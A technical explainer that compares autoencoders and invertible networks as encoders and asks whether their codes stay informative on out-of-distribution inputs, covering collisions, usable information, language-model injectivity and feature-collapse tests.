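# Autoencoder or invertible network: which encodings stay informative on out-of-distribution inputs

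## Encoders, codes and unfamiliar inputs

An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an input such as an image into a list of numbers, called its code, encoding or representation. A second model, often a simple classifier, then takes the code as input instead of the image. Engineers use this approach mostly because they can train one encoder on plentiful unlabelled data and reuse it for tasks where labels are scarce. But an encoder in use will eventually receive inputs unlike the ones it was trained on.

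In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) trained two encoders, a variational autoencoder and an invertible network, on 24,000 coloured images drawn equally from handwritten letters, pictures of clothing and handwritten Japanese characters. They then gave the encoders handwritten digits with familiar colours but unfamiliar shapes. The task was to produce a code from which a classifier could tell a 3 from an 8 without relying on colour. They conjectured that the invertible network's codes would be more robust on unfamiliar data, since an autoencoder could give a new input the same code as an old one.

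### Autoencoders and the bottleneck

An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder f that turns the input x into a code z and a decoder g that turns z into a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both together to reduce a reconstruction loss, commonly the squared difference between x and g(f(x)), averaged over the training data. If the code were as large as the input, the networks could simply copy the input, so designers usually make the code much smaller. This small code is called the bottleneck. In the coloured-digit experiment, the autoencoder had to compress an image of two to three thousand numbers into a couple of hundred.

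*A Review of Change of Variable Formulas for Generative Modeling* (Köthe, 2023) gives a small example. Each input is a pair (x₁, x₂) in which both numbers have mean zero, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 1/4. The autoencoder's code can hold only one number. The best choice is to keep x₁ and reconstruct the pair as (x₁, 0), which gives an average squared error of 1/4; keeping x₂ instead would give an error of 1. The input (1, 0.5) therefore gets the code 1 and is reconstructed as (1, 0). The input (1, 4) also gets the code 1, although its second number lies eight standard deviations from the training average. The autoencoder dropped the direction in which its training data varied least, but later data may not vary least in that direction.

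The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, makes the code noisy. For each dimension of the code the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the code is a random draw, z = μ + σε, with ε taken from a standard normal distribution. The loss gains a second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this input lies from a fixed standard normal. Per dimension it comes to

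½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, the penalty is zero and the code is pure noise. An encoder that places one input at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, so that the decoder can tell it apart from others, pays about 3.8 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The β-VAE puts a weight on this charge:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL divergence.

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) treat the KL term as an upper bound on the average information the code can carry per input across the data. Raising β therefore narrows the bottleneck even when the number of code dimensions stays the same.

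They also looked at what a narrow bottleneck leaves out. They had a simplified model reconstruct white shapes on a black background from the factors that had generated them (position, size, shape, rotation), and slowly raised its permitted capacity. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions captured only position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the identity of the shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position came first because drawing a shape a few pixels off greatly increases the pixel-by-pixel error. This order is unhelpful for classifying shapes, and the loss doesn't correct it because it has no term for what a later classifier will need.

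### Invertible networks

An invertible network has no bottleneck. Its code has exactly as many numbers as the input, every input has one code, and running the network backwards recovers the input. The usual building block is the coupling layer. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, split the input into two halves and shift one by an amount that depends on the other:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁).

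The inverse of this additive layer is x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₂ − m(y₁). The function m can be any neural network and need not be invertible, because the layer leaves x₁ unchanged and the inverse can recompute m(x₁) from y₁.

The affine layer of Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, scales as well as shifts. Each layer leaves half its input alone, so designers alternate the halves. With the second half now the untouched one, the affine layer is

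z₂ = y₂, z₁ = y₁ × exp(s(y₂)) + t(y₂),

and its inverse is y₂ = z₂, y₁ = (z₁ − t(z₂)) × exp(−s(z₂)).

For the input (2, −3) and m(a) = a², the additive layer gives (2, −3 + 4) = (2, 1). If the affine layer has scale exp(s(b)) = 2^b and shift t(b) = 3b, the first number becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, and the code is (7, 1). To invert the affine layer, we use the second number, 1, to compute the scale 2 and the shift 3, which gives (7 − 3) / 2 = 2. Inverting the additive layer then gives 1 − 2² = −3, which recovers the input (2, −3). The layers can be inverted even though m sends both 2 and −2 to 4.

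Real networks stack many such layers. At least three additive layers are needed for every dimension to influence every other, and the *NICE* networks used four. The invertible network for the coloured digits had three levels, each with sixteen steps.

Training needs an objective, and reconstruction error will not serve, because it is zero from the start. Invertibility supplies another one. If q is a simple density over codes, usually a standard normal, the change-of-variables formula gives the probability density that the network assigns to an input:

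log p(x) = log q(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|.

The determinant measures how much the network stretches or shrinks volume around x. An additive layer leaves volume unchanged and contributes a factor of 1, while the affine layer above contributes its scale, 2. For the input (2, −3), log q(7, 1) is −26.84, and adding log 2 = 0.69 gives −26.14. If this input were in the training data, training would adjust m, s and t to raise that figure. An invertible network trained to maximise this likelihood is a normalizing flow. Without the determinant term, which lowers the score when the network shrinks volume, the network could raise its score on every input by shrinking all codes towards zero.

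In *NICE*, Dinh and colleagues call the network and its inverse a "perfect auto-encoder pair". This is true in exact arithmetic, so training determines only how the information is arranged within the code. But the likelihood, like the reconstruction loss, is averaged over the training data, so the arrangement for other inputs depends on chance and the architecture.

### Distribution shift, nuisance factors and spurious correlation

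A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with such shifts and describes data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. The later data may come from new domains, as when a tumour classifier trained on slides from a few hospitals is used in another. In other cases the domains stay the same but their proportions change, which is a problem if the model performs poorly on a domain that was rare in training. One model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution (ID), and others are out-of-distribution (OOD).

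A nuisance factor, s, is a property of the input that should not influence the prediction of the label y. For the digits, it is colour. A spurious correlation is an association between s and y that holds in the training data but not later. Kehrenberg and colleagues used an extreme one, in which each digit in the classifier's training data had its own colour (every 0 was a shade of cyan, every 1 blue and every 8 red), while the test digits were coloured randomly. A classifier can do very well on this training data by using colour alone.

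The coloured-digit case contains two separate shifts. The encoder is trained on letters, clothing and Japanese characters, then applied to digits. The classifier that reads its codes is trained on digits whose colour predicts their class, then tested on digits whose colour does not. To handle the classifier's shift, the method trains the encoder on a representative set, which is labelled with s but not with y and in which the two are unrelated. From these data the encoder can learn to keep colour out of the codes it passes to the classifier. Ideally, a representative set resembles the deployment data. The letters, clothing and Japanese characters were used to simulate the case where no such set is available.

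Recoloured digits are a convenient but limited test. Koh and colleagues point out that robustness to a synthetic shift need not carry over to shifts that arise in practice, so a result on coloured digits is stronger evidence about a mechanism than about performance in settings such as hospitals.

### Three senses of "informative"

The literature uses "informative" in at least three senses, and a code can stay informative on out-of-distribution inputs in one sense but not in another.

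In the weakest sense, the information is present in the code. The measure is mutual information, I(Y; Z), the amount by which knowing the code reduces uncertainty about y, with no limit on the effort of working it out. Processing an input can never increase it. An invertible map leaves it exactly as it was, and a bottleneck may reduce it. For VAEs, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, derive bounds on the information that the code holds about the input:

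H − D ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ R.

Here H is the entropy of the data, D is the average reconstruction loss (as a negative log-likelihood) and R is the average KL term. All three are averages over one data distribution, so values computed on letters and clothing do not show how much the code retains about a digit. They also do not show which information the code retains. For example, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) calls a code dimension informative when its expected KL divergence exceeds a threshold, which measures only the amount of information.

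In a more demanding sense, a code is informative only if a simple classifier can read the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher. The paper defines usable information relative to a family of permitted readers, as the amount by which the code lowers the best average log loss that any reader in the family can reach. If the family includes every possible reader, this measure reduces to mutual information. If the family is restricted, computation can create usable information, as decryption does, and can also destroy it.

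The additive layer from the worked example loses no information, but it can make classes that were linearly separable inseparable. Let x₁ be −2, 0 or 2, let x₂ be 0 or 1, and let the label be x₂. A linear classifier can predict the label perfectly from the input. The layer changes the second number to x₂ + x₁², which is 4, 0 and 4 for label 0 and 5, 1 and 5 for label 1. No straight line now separates the two labels, and the best linear classifier gets five of the six points right.

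Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, found the same effect in trained networks. They encoded the top halves of handwritten digits with an invertible network of 30 coupling layers and tested the codes with a linear classifier, which scores about 85% on the raw pixels. Training with one objective raised accuracy above that baseline, while training the same architecture with another, designed to make the linear classifier fail, lowered it well below. Mutual information was identical throughout. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that a code holding the label in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of information but little that is usable. An invertible encoder therefore preserves the information, at least in theory, but how easily a classifier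 can use it depends on training.

In the strictest sense, a code stays informative if a classifier trained before the shift still reads it correctly afterwards. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, measured how much this can differ from readability. Each of their images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a 0 always accompanied a car and a 1 a plane; after the shift, the pairing was random. Using the frozen codes of a plain autoencoder, a linear classifier trained on shifted data identified the photograph correctly 81.1% of the time. A linear classifier trained on the original data managed about 51% on the same codes, which is close to chance. The codes still contained readable information about the photograph, but the original classifier had evidently relied on the digit. Which figure matters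 depends on whether the user will have labelled data from after the shift.

### What a practitioner has to check

Choosing an encoder for data that will shift, or judging one already in use, involves four questions. It is best to answer them in order, because if the encoder fails on one, the later answers may be worthless.

1. Do different inputs collide, meaning that they receive the same code or codes too close to tell apart? If a familiar and an unfamiliar input share a code, no classifier can separate them afterwards.
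2. If the network is invertible, does the inverse hold on the new inputs? Computers round numbers, and Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, found that the inverse can magnify rounding errors until the reconstruction fails, on OOD data in particular.
3. Which part of the code does the classifier receive? In the coloured-digit experiment the invertible code had a kept part, which went to the classifier, and a removed part, meant to absorb colour. Invertibility covers the two together and guarantees nothing about the kept part alone.
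4. What can a classifier read from that part after the shift, and does it need new labels to do so?

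## What the many-to-one argument establishes

Kehrenberg and colleagues give the argument for their conjecture in two sentences, as one of several reasons for choosing an invertible network. They write only that collisions "could" happen in an autoencoder. An invertible network is a bijection (each input has one code and each code belongs to one input), so all relevant information must be "stored somewhere" in the code. Set out in steps, the argument is:

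1. An autoencoder can give a familiar and an unfamiliar input the same code.
2. An invertible network never gives two inputs the same code.
3. A classifier cannot separate inputs that share a code. If the codes differ, they still hold whatever distinguishes the inputs.
4. So the codes of an invertible network are more robust on out-of-distribution data.

The first three statements are correct, at least in exact arithmetic, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. It also requires that autoencoders map different inputs that occur in practice to the same code, and that invertible networks keep the codes of those inputs far enough apart for a classifier to distinguish them.

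### What a bijection preserves

The guarantee on the invertible side has a short proof. Let F be the invertible network and y the label. The network computes the code from the input, and processing cannot add information, so I(y; F(x)) is at most I(y; x). But running the network backwards computes the input from the code, so I(y; x) is also at most I(y; F(x)). The two are therefore equal:

I(y; x) = I(y; F(x)).

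*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) starts from this identity to analyse why classifiers fail on shifted data. The identity is useful for out-of-distribution inputs because its proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. When a network trained on letters and clothing receives digits, both sides of the equation may change, but they remain equal. Autoencoders have no comparable guarantee, since a low reconstruction error on the training data doesn't limit what the encoder loses on other inputs. However, the identity applies only to the code as a whole.

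### Collisions that a smaller code must produce

A continuous encoder whose code has fewer dimensions than its input cannot be one-to-one on the whole input space. The proof is easy for an encoder f that maps points in the plane to single numbers. For each point on a circle, we subtract the opposite point's code from the point's own code. Moving half a turn around the circle swaps the two points, so the difference changes sign. Since f is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere along the way, which means two opposite points share a code. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends the result to any number of dimensions. The circle can be arbitrarily small and centred anywhere, so there are pairs of inputs that share a code near every input.

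Digital images are discrete, so we can count them. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 2,352 eight-bit values, or 18,816 bits. A code of 256 numbers, roughly the size used by the autoencoder in the coloured-digit experiment, takes up 8,192 bits at ordinary 32-bit precision. On average, at least 2^10,624 possible images therefore share each code. Nearly all of these images look like random noise, though, and the count doesn't show whether any two images that a camera might produce share a code.

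The earlier autoencoder that kept only x₁ shows the kind of collision that would matter. In the extreme case, all training inputs lie on the line x₂ = 0, so the code x₁ reconstructs them with no error. The unseen input (1, 3) then gets the same code as the familiar input (1, 0). If the label depends on x₂, no classifier can recover it from this code, however much labelled data it has. This problem doesn't show up in the training loss, which is zero.

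An additive coupling layer avoids the collision. The two inputs become (1, m(1)) and (1, 3 + m(1)), which are 3 apart whatever function m the network has learned.

### Exact collisions and near-collisions

The autoencoder in this example ignores x₂ completely, which a trained encoder would hardly ever do. Under a general linear encoder z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the codes of (1, 0) and (1, 3) differ by 3w₂, so they coincide only if w₂ is exactly zero. If the weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, this has probability zero. Training on the line doesn't change w₂, because its gradient is proportional to x₂, which is zero for every training input. In higher dimensions, a linear encoder gives two given inputs the same code only if every weight vector is exactly perpendicular to the difference between them. With random weights this also has probability zero, even if the code is a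 single number.

Suppose w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.01. The input (1, 3) now has the code 1.03, so it no longer collides with (1, 0) but does collide with (1.03, 0), a point on the training line that may never have occurred in the training data. Feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar input's code falls among the familiar codes, can therefore happen even if no input the encoder has seen has exactly that code.

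Whether a classifier can use the difference between 1 and 1.03 depends on how much else moves the code. In a VAE whose codes have a spread of σ = 0.3, the two means are 0.1 standard deviations apart. Someone who sees one code, and has to say which of two equally likely inputs produced it, does best to pick the nearer mean. The probability of being right is

Φ(d/2),

where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For d = 0.1 this is Φ(0.05), or about 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin. At d = 2 it is 84%, and at d = 4 it is 98%. Without the noise, the code would settle the question and so carry one bit of information about it. With the noise it carries about 0.002 bits.

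A user can avoid the sampling noise by passing the mean to the classifier instead of a draw, but ordinary variation in the inputs can also obscure the effect of x₂. If x₁ varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.3, for reasons unrelated to the label, then a shift of 0.03 due to x₂ is just as hard to detect in this one-number code.

Invertible networks can have near-collisions too. An affine layer that rescales x₂ is bijective for any nonzero scale, however small. If the scale is 0.01, the two inputs get the codes (1, 0) and (1, 0.03). If rounding or noise then changes each number by about 0.3, a reader again tells the inputs apart 52% of the time.

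Normalizing flows have some advantage here, but it comes from how they are trained. Suppose the training inputs are not exactly on the line but have a standard deviation of 0.1 in x₂, and that the network codes x₂ as a·x₂. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood is log a − a²(0.1)²/2, which is highest at a = 10. The flow therefore stretches the direction in which its training data hardly vary, and the unseen input (1, 3) gets the code (1, 30), far from the codes of the training inputs. An autoencoder would have dropped this direction. However, the determinant term in the likelihood causes the stretching, and a deep network can use a different scale in each region, so the training data do not fix the scale around (1, 3).

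### Language models without exact collisions

The absence of exact collisions means little, because language models have this property even though nobody designed them to be invertible. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, which split a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector at each position from that token and those before it. The model uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token, so we can treat that vector as a code for the whole prompt. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 numbers however long the prompt is. These models avoid exact collisions even though several of their components are many-to-one when taken alone.

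But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely get different codes. (A map is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output.) The proof extends the reasoning about the weight w₂:

1. Fix two prompts and consider the squared distance between their codes as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that around every point a convergent power series describes it. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
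2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the prompts. If they differ in the last token, the network can simply pass that token through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first token that differs to the last position.
3. Random starting weights therefore miss the colliding set with probability one. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they miss the colliding sets of all pairs at once.
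4. A step of gradient descent almost never squeezes a region with volume into a set without any, so after any finite number of steps the weights still miss the colliding sets with probability one.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, smooth activation functions, random initialisation from a continuous distribution, step sizes between 0 and 1, and exact arithmetic. Smoothness is a mild requirement in practice, since all 18 widely used models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked met it. Exact arithmetic is a less realistic assumption. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) points out that the proof doesn't cover clipping weights or gradients, or training at low precision. He also stresses that the proof depends on the set of prompts being finite.

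Digital images also form a finite set, so the same reasoning covers many autoencoders. In exact arithmetic, a linear encoder with random weights would give every possible image its own code, even if the code were one number long. A standard encoder with smooth activations would do the same at initialisation. The most important exception is the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two inputs produce −1 and −2, both become 0, and this can happen with positive probability. Jacobsen and colleagues name ReLU and subsampling as ordinary sources of lost information, and the autoencoder in the coloured-digit experiment used ReLU. Still, a bottleneck alone does not make two given inputs likely to share exactly the same code, so the absence of shared codes is a poor way to distinguish invertible networks from autoencoders.

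Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, and compared the codes of all pairs, about 5 billion, in each of six language models. No pair came closer than their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest codes, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results, which they count as more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions. In two of the models, the closest pairs they inspected were pieces of computer code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

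A distance of 0.620 can only be judged against the size of the disturbances. Von Strauss relates the two through the separation margin, the smallest distance between the codes of any two inputs in a set. Disturbances smaller than half the margin leave all codes distinct, while larger ones can merge the closest pair. Rounding each of d numbers to a grid with step δ moves a code by at most √d × δ/2, so codes cannot collide if δ is smaller than the margin divided by √d. With 4,096 numbers, √d is 64, so a margin of 0.64 rules out collisions for any step below 0.01.

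When von Strauss rounded the codes of Llama-3.1-8B to 8 bits per number, no two prompts collided. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs did, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the models' weights, not the codes.

Other work finds near-collisions without deliberate rounding. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the codes of distinct sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow longer, until floating-point numbers can no longer represent the difference. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, which gives no minimum distance. *TIDE* (2026) similarly reports that, in a Llama model with one billion parameters, certain pairs of ordinary tokens had very similar internal vectors through most layers when placed in the same 250 template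 sentences. For pairs of numbers, the vectors were still close in the last layer, which is a problem if the answer depends on which number the prompt contained.

Codes that are far apart may still differ only in ways that don't matter. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 random passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was always "dog", yet in the last layer of each of the three models they tested, all the codes were at least about 3.5 apart. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from these codes to the model's output probabilities. In exact arithmetic, even the next-token probabilities would almost surely identify the whole prompt.

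Injectivity also does not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and found that its margin, relative to the average length of the codes, stayed at about 0.2 throughout training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how relying on the mere presence of information can go wrong. They tried to match the internal states of language models to the steps of a simple algorithm that works out who receives an object in sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". They tested each match by swapping the corresponding parts of the internal state between two inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

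A flexible non-linear map between states and algorithm gave a perfect match even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match. The random models' codes still identified the input, so a sufficiently powerful map could compute the rest. This is the practical reason to measure usable information, which counts only what a restricted family of maps can extract.

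### Raw pixels as an invertible code

The simplest invertible encoder is the identity map, which returns the image unchanged. It gives different images different codes, can be inverted without rounding error, and preserves all information about every label under every distribution. If invertibility were enough to make a code robust, raw pixels would be as robust as the output of any invertible network, and there would be no reason to train one.

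In one experiment, Kehrenberg and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise smiling in photographs of faces, using training data in which smiling coincided perfectly with gender. Their method was more accurate and fairer than a baseline classifier given the raw pixels. Raw pixels are already a bijective code, so the improvement must have come from what the encoder had learned about separating gender from the rest of the image.

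Bijective codes can also be worse than pixels. Tschannen and colleagues showed this by training a network to produce bijective codes that defeat a linear classifier. They also describe a hypothetical encoder that compresses each image into a PNG file. This loses no information, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the original pixels. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018) similarly concludes that maximising the information between the whole input and its code is often not enough to produce a useful representation.

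Sometimes a useful encoder has to bring codes closer together. In another experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used a network that could be invertible but did not have to be. They started it near the identity map and added random noise to the digit images, so an encoder that preserved all information would have to preserve the noise too. They trained the network to maximize an estimate of the information shared by the codes of the top and bottom halves of each digit. As training went on, a linear classifier read the digits more accurately from the codes, while the network became steadily harder to invert. They conclude that the network was suppressing much of the noise.

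The same applies to nuisance factors. A classifier that ignores colour must give a red 3 and a blue 3 the same prediction, so the difference between them has to be discarded somewhere between image and prediction. An autoencoder's encoder can discard it, but may also discard a difference that matters. An invertible encoder preserves both, so colour has to be removed later, either by the classifier or by whoever decides which part of the code to discard.

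## Checking whether an encoder gives unfamiliar inputs familiar codes

Exact collisions are rare, so it is useful to check for near-collisions among the kinds of input the encoder will actually receive. This requires the trained encoder, its training data, held-out data of the same kind and a sample of unfamiliar inputs.

### Tests for collisions

The quickest test is to measure the distance from each unfamiliar input's code to the nearest training code and compare it with the same distance for held-out familiar inputs. For example, suppose the earlier linear encoder, with the code x₁ + 0.01x₂, has training inputs that all lie on the line x₂ = 0 and have codes spaced 0.05 apart. A held-out familiar input then has a code at most 0.025 from the nearest training code. The unfamiliar input (1, 3) has the code 1.03, which is only 0.02 from the training code 1.05, so its code doesn't show that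 it is unfamiliar.

This test can miss a collision between two unfamiliar inputs. In the coloured-digit task, an encoder could send every unfamiliar digit to a single spot far from all its training codes. The distances to the training codes would be large, but no classifier could tell a 3 from an 8. Measuring distances among the unfamiliar codes, especially between inputs with different labels, would detect this. A large distance can also have an irrelevant cause. For example, the code may differ from the training codes in the numbers that respond to brightness but not in those that respond to shape.

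Another test fits a probability density to the training codes and computes that density at the code of each unfamiliar input. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) did this with one Gaussian per class in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, then tested them on pictures of clothing. The densities of clothing and digits overlapped in two older architectures, LeNet and VGG-16, but not in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, a constraint explained below.

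The usual measure of how much familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap is the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher density than a random unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is chance. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) repeated the comparison in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, and the ordinary VGG-16 still scored 0.93.

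A high density does not prove a collision either. Suppose the training codes have 256 numbers each and follow a standard normal distribution. Nearly all of them then lie about 16 from the origin and about 23 from one another. If an unfamiliar input has a code of all zeros, that code has a higher density than any training code and lies closer to the training codes than they do to each other. The input would look familiar on both tests, although no training code lies within 10 of its code.

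We can also test an encoder by searching for a second input with the same code. If an encoder turns 784 pixels into 19 numbers, there are at least 765 independent directions in which a small change to the image leaves the code the same, to a first approximation. For the linear encoder above, one such direction is (−0.01, 1). Three steps along it lead from (1, 0) to (0.97, 3), and both points have code 1, since 0.97 + 0.03 = 1. With a nonlinear encoder, we can start from an unfamiliar image and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until its code matches that of a chosen training image. Because a code smaller than the input guarantees that some inputs share a code, finding such a pair tells us little unless the resulting image resembles something that could occur in use. A failed search is also weak evidence that no such image exists, because gradient descent may have got stuck.

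If the encoder has a decoder, comparing inputs with their reconstructions can sometimes rule out a collision. Two inputs with the same code have the same reconstruction, so their distances from it must add up to at least the distance between the inputs. If two images are 10 apart and their reconstruction errors, measured as distances, are 3 and 4, their codes must differ, although the codes may be close if the decoder magnifies small differences. The autoencoder that keeps only x₁ decodes both (1, 0) and (1, 3) as (1, 0). The errors are 0 and 3, which add up to the distance between the inputs, so the comparison can't rule out a collision, and these inputs do share a code.

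A poor reconstruction is weaker evidence about the encoder than a good one, because the decoder may be at fault. It has not been trained on codes outside the familiar region. A low average error can also hide the loss of a detail that covers only a few pixels, such as a small tumour.

### What autoencoders do with unfamiliar images

In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) trained autoencoders on handwritten digits and then gave them images of random pixels. The codes were 2 to 19 numbers long. The noise came in ten sets of 70,000 images, each set with a different distribution of pixel brightness. Autoencoders with small codes decoded the noise as digits, and with the smallest codes, images from the same set could come out as different digits. Autoencoders with larger codes decoded the noise as a "generalized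 character", which looked like handwriting but was not one of the training digits. A given autoencoder produced similar characters for all ten sets, with some difference between dark and bright noise, but the character changed with the code size and the random seed.

Agarwala and colleagues found evidence that the autoencoder gave noise different codes from digits, and that its decoder turned these different codes into similar images. For each code, they computed a matrix describing how small changes to the code grow or shrink when the autoencoder decodes it and encodes the result again. The matrix's eigenvalues measure this stretching. Because the matrix depends only on the code, two inputs with the same code must have the same eigenvalues. For many of the noise sets, the average eigenvalue was well away from the average for digits, even when the decoded images looked like digits, so the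 codes must have differed.

Agarwala and colleagues also conclude that the codes were "quite different", but this is less certain because they inferred it from the eigenvalues. Their autoencoders used ReLU activations, so the slope of the network jumps at certain boundaries. Two codes on either side of a boundary can be close together and still have different eigenvalues. Measuring the distances between codes directly would show how far apart they were.

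Random pixels are an extreme case, but autoencoders also reconstruct some other unfamiliar images almost perfectly. This is a known problem in anomaly detection. Engineers often train an autoencoder on normal data and treat a high reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly, but *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) reviews several papers that found low errors on real anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) repeats the warning for reinforcement learning. The method would work well if every unfamiliar input received a familiar code, because the decoder would then return a familiar image instead of the input.

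Bouman and Heskes also produced such failures deliberately. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7, decoded a grid of codes, and passed the resulting images through the autoencoder again. One image that resembled none of the three digits was reconstructed with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. With an autoencoder trained on 0 and 1, an image mixing features of both had an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 on the training images. The failures did not always occur, and depended on the random seed and the choice of digits. In some runs, the regions of low error disappeared in one epoch of training and reappeared in the next.

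These numbers show that collapse isn't inevitable, but not how common it is. The images came from the decoder, whereas the decoder may be unable to produce a photograph from a new camera. Bouman and Heskes note that a real image with the same code as one of their decoded images could have a different error, because the encoder is many-to-one.

A slightly extended example from Bouman and Heskes shows how an autoencoder can preserve one unfamiliar input and collapse another. All training inputs are multiples of (1, 1), say between (0, 0) and (5, 5). The code is the average of the two numbers, and the decoder repeats it, so the training error is zero. The input (100, 100) gets the code 100, far from any training code, and the decoder returns it perfectly. The input (3, −1) gets the code 1 and comes back as (1, 1). The outcome depends on the direction in which an input departs from the training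 data. Bouman and Heskes suggest that deeper ReLU networks can behave similarly beyond the edge of their training data, where no more units switch on or off and the network becomes linear.

It therefore helps to look at distances and reconstructions together. If an input has a familiar code but a clearly wrong reconstruction, as (3, −1) does, the encoder has probably discarded what made it different. If the reconstruction is wrong but the code is far from the training codes, as seems to have happened with some of the random pixels, the code may still hold information that a classifier could use. Training a classifier on the codes is then a better test than looking at the decoder's output.

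### Feature collapse and the bi-Lipschitz condition

Most research on feature collapse concerns encoders trained as part of a classifier, whose code is the output of one of the last layers. Training rewards such an encoder even less than an autoencoder for preserving what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs, because its loss depends only on the predicted labels. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that a classifier may do better on its training data by exploiting a spurious correlation and discarding much of the rest of the input. If an unfamiliar input differs from familiar ones only in what the encoder discards, its code will fall among theirs.

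The usual remedy is to make the encoder f approximately bi-Lipschitz:

L₁ × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x − x′‖, with L₁ > 0.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs. The lower bound prevents collapse by keeping the codes of distant inputs apart. The upper bound keeps small changes to the input from causing large changes in the code. Suppose two inputs are 3 apart and the noise in the codes has a standard deviation of about 0.3. If L₁ = 0.01, the codes may be only 0.03 apart, in which case a reader identifies the right input just 52% of the time, as calculated earlier. If L₁ = 0.5, the codes are at least 1.5 apart, or five standard deviations, and the reader is right at least 99% of the time.

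A continuous encoder whose code has fewer dimensions than its input must give some different inputs the same code, so it cannot satisfy the lower bound for all inputs. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, accept this and aim to preserve distances only approximately. They also think strict preservation would be undesirable, because it can push the network towards the identity map.

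A gradient penalty can encourage the condition by adding a term to the loss that grows when the output responds too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. Computing the penalty is slow because training must differentiate a derivative. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, note that the trained network may still violate the condition.

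Spectral normalisation constrains the weights instead. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and dividing the matrix by this number limits the stretching. This alone gives only an upper bound on how much distances between inputs can grow. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most α < 1, it can cancel at most a share α of the distance between two inputs, so the block multiplies distances by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. The same condition makes the block invertible, provided its input and output have the same dimension.

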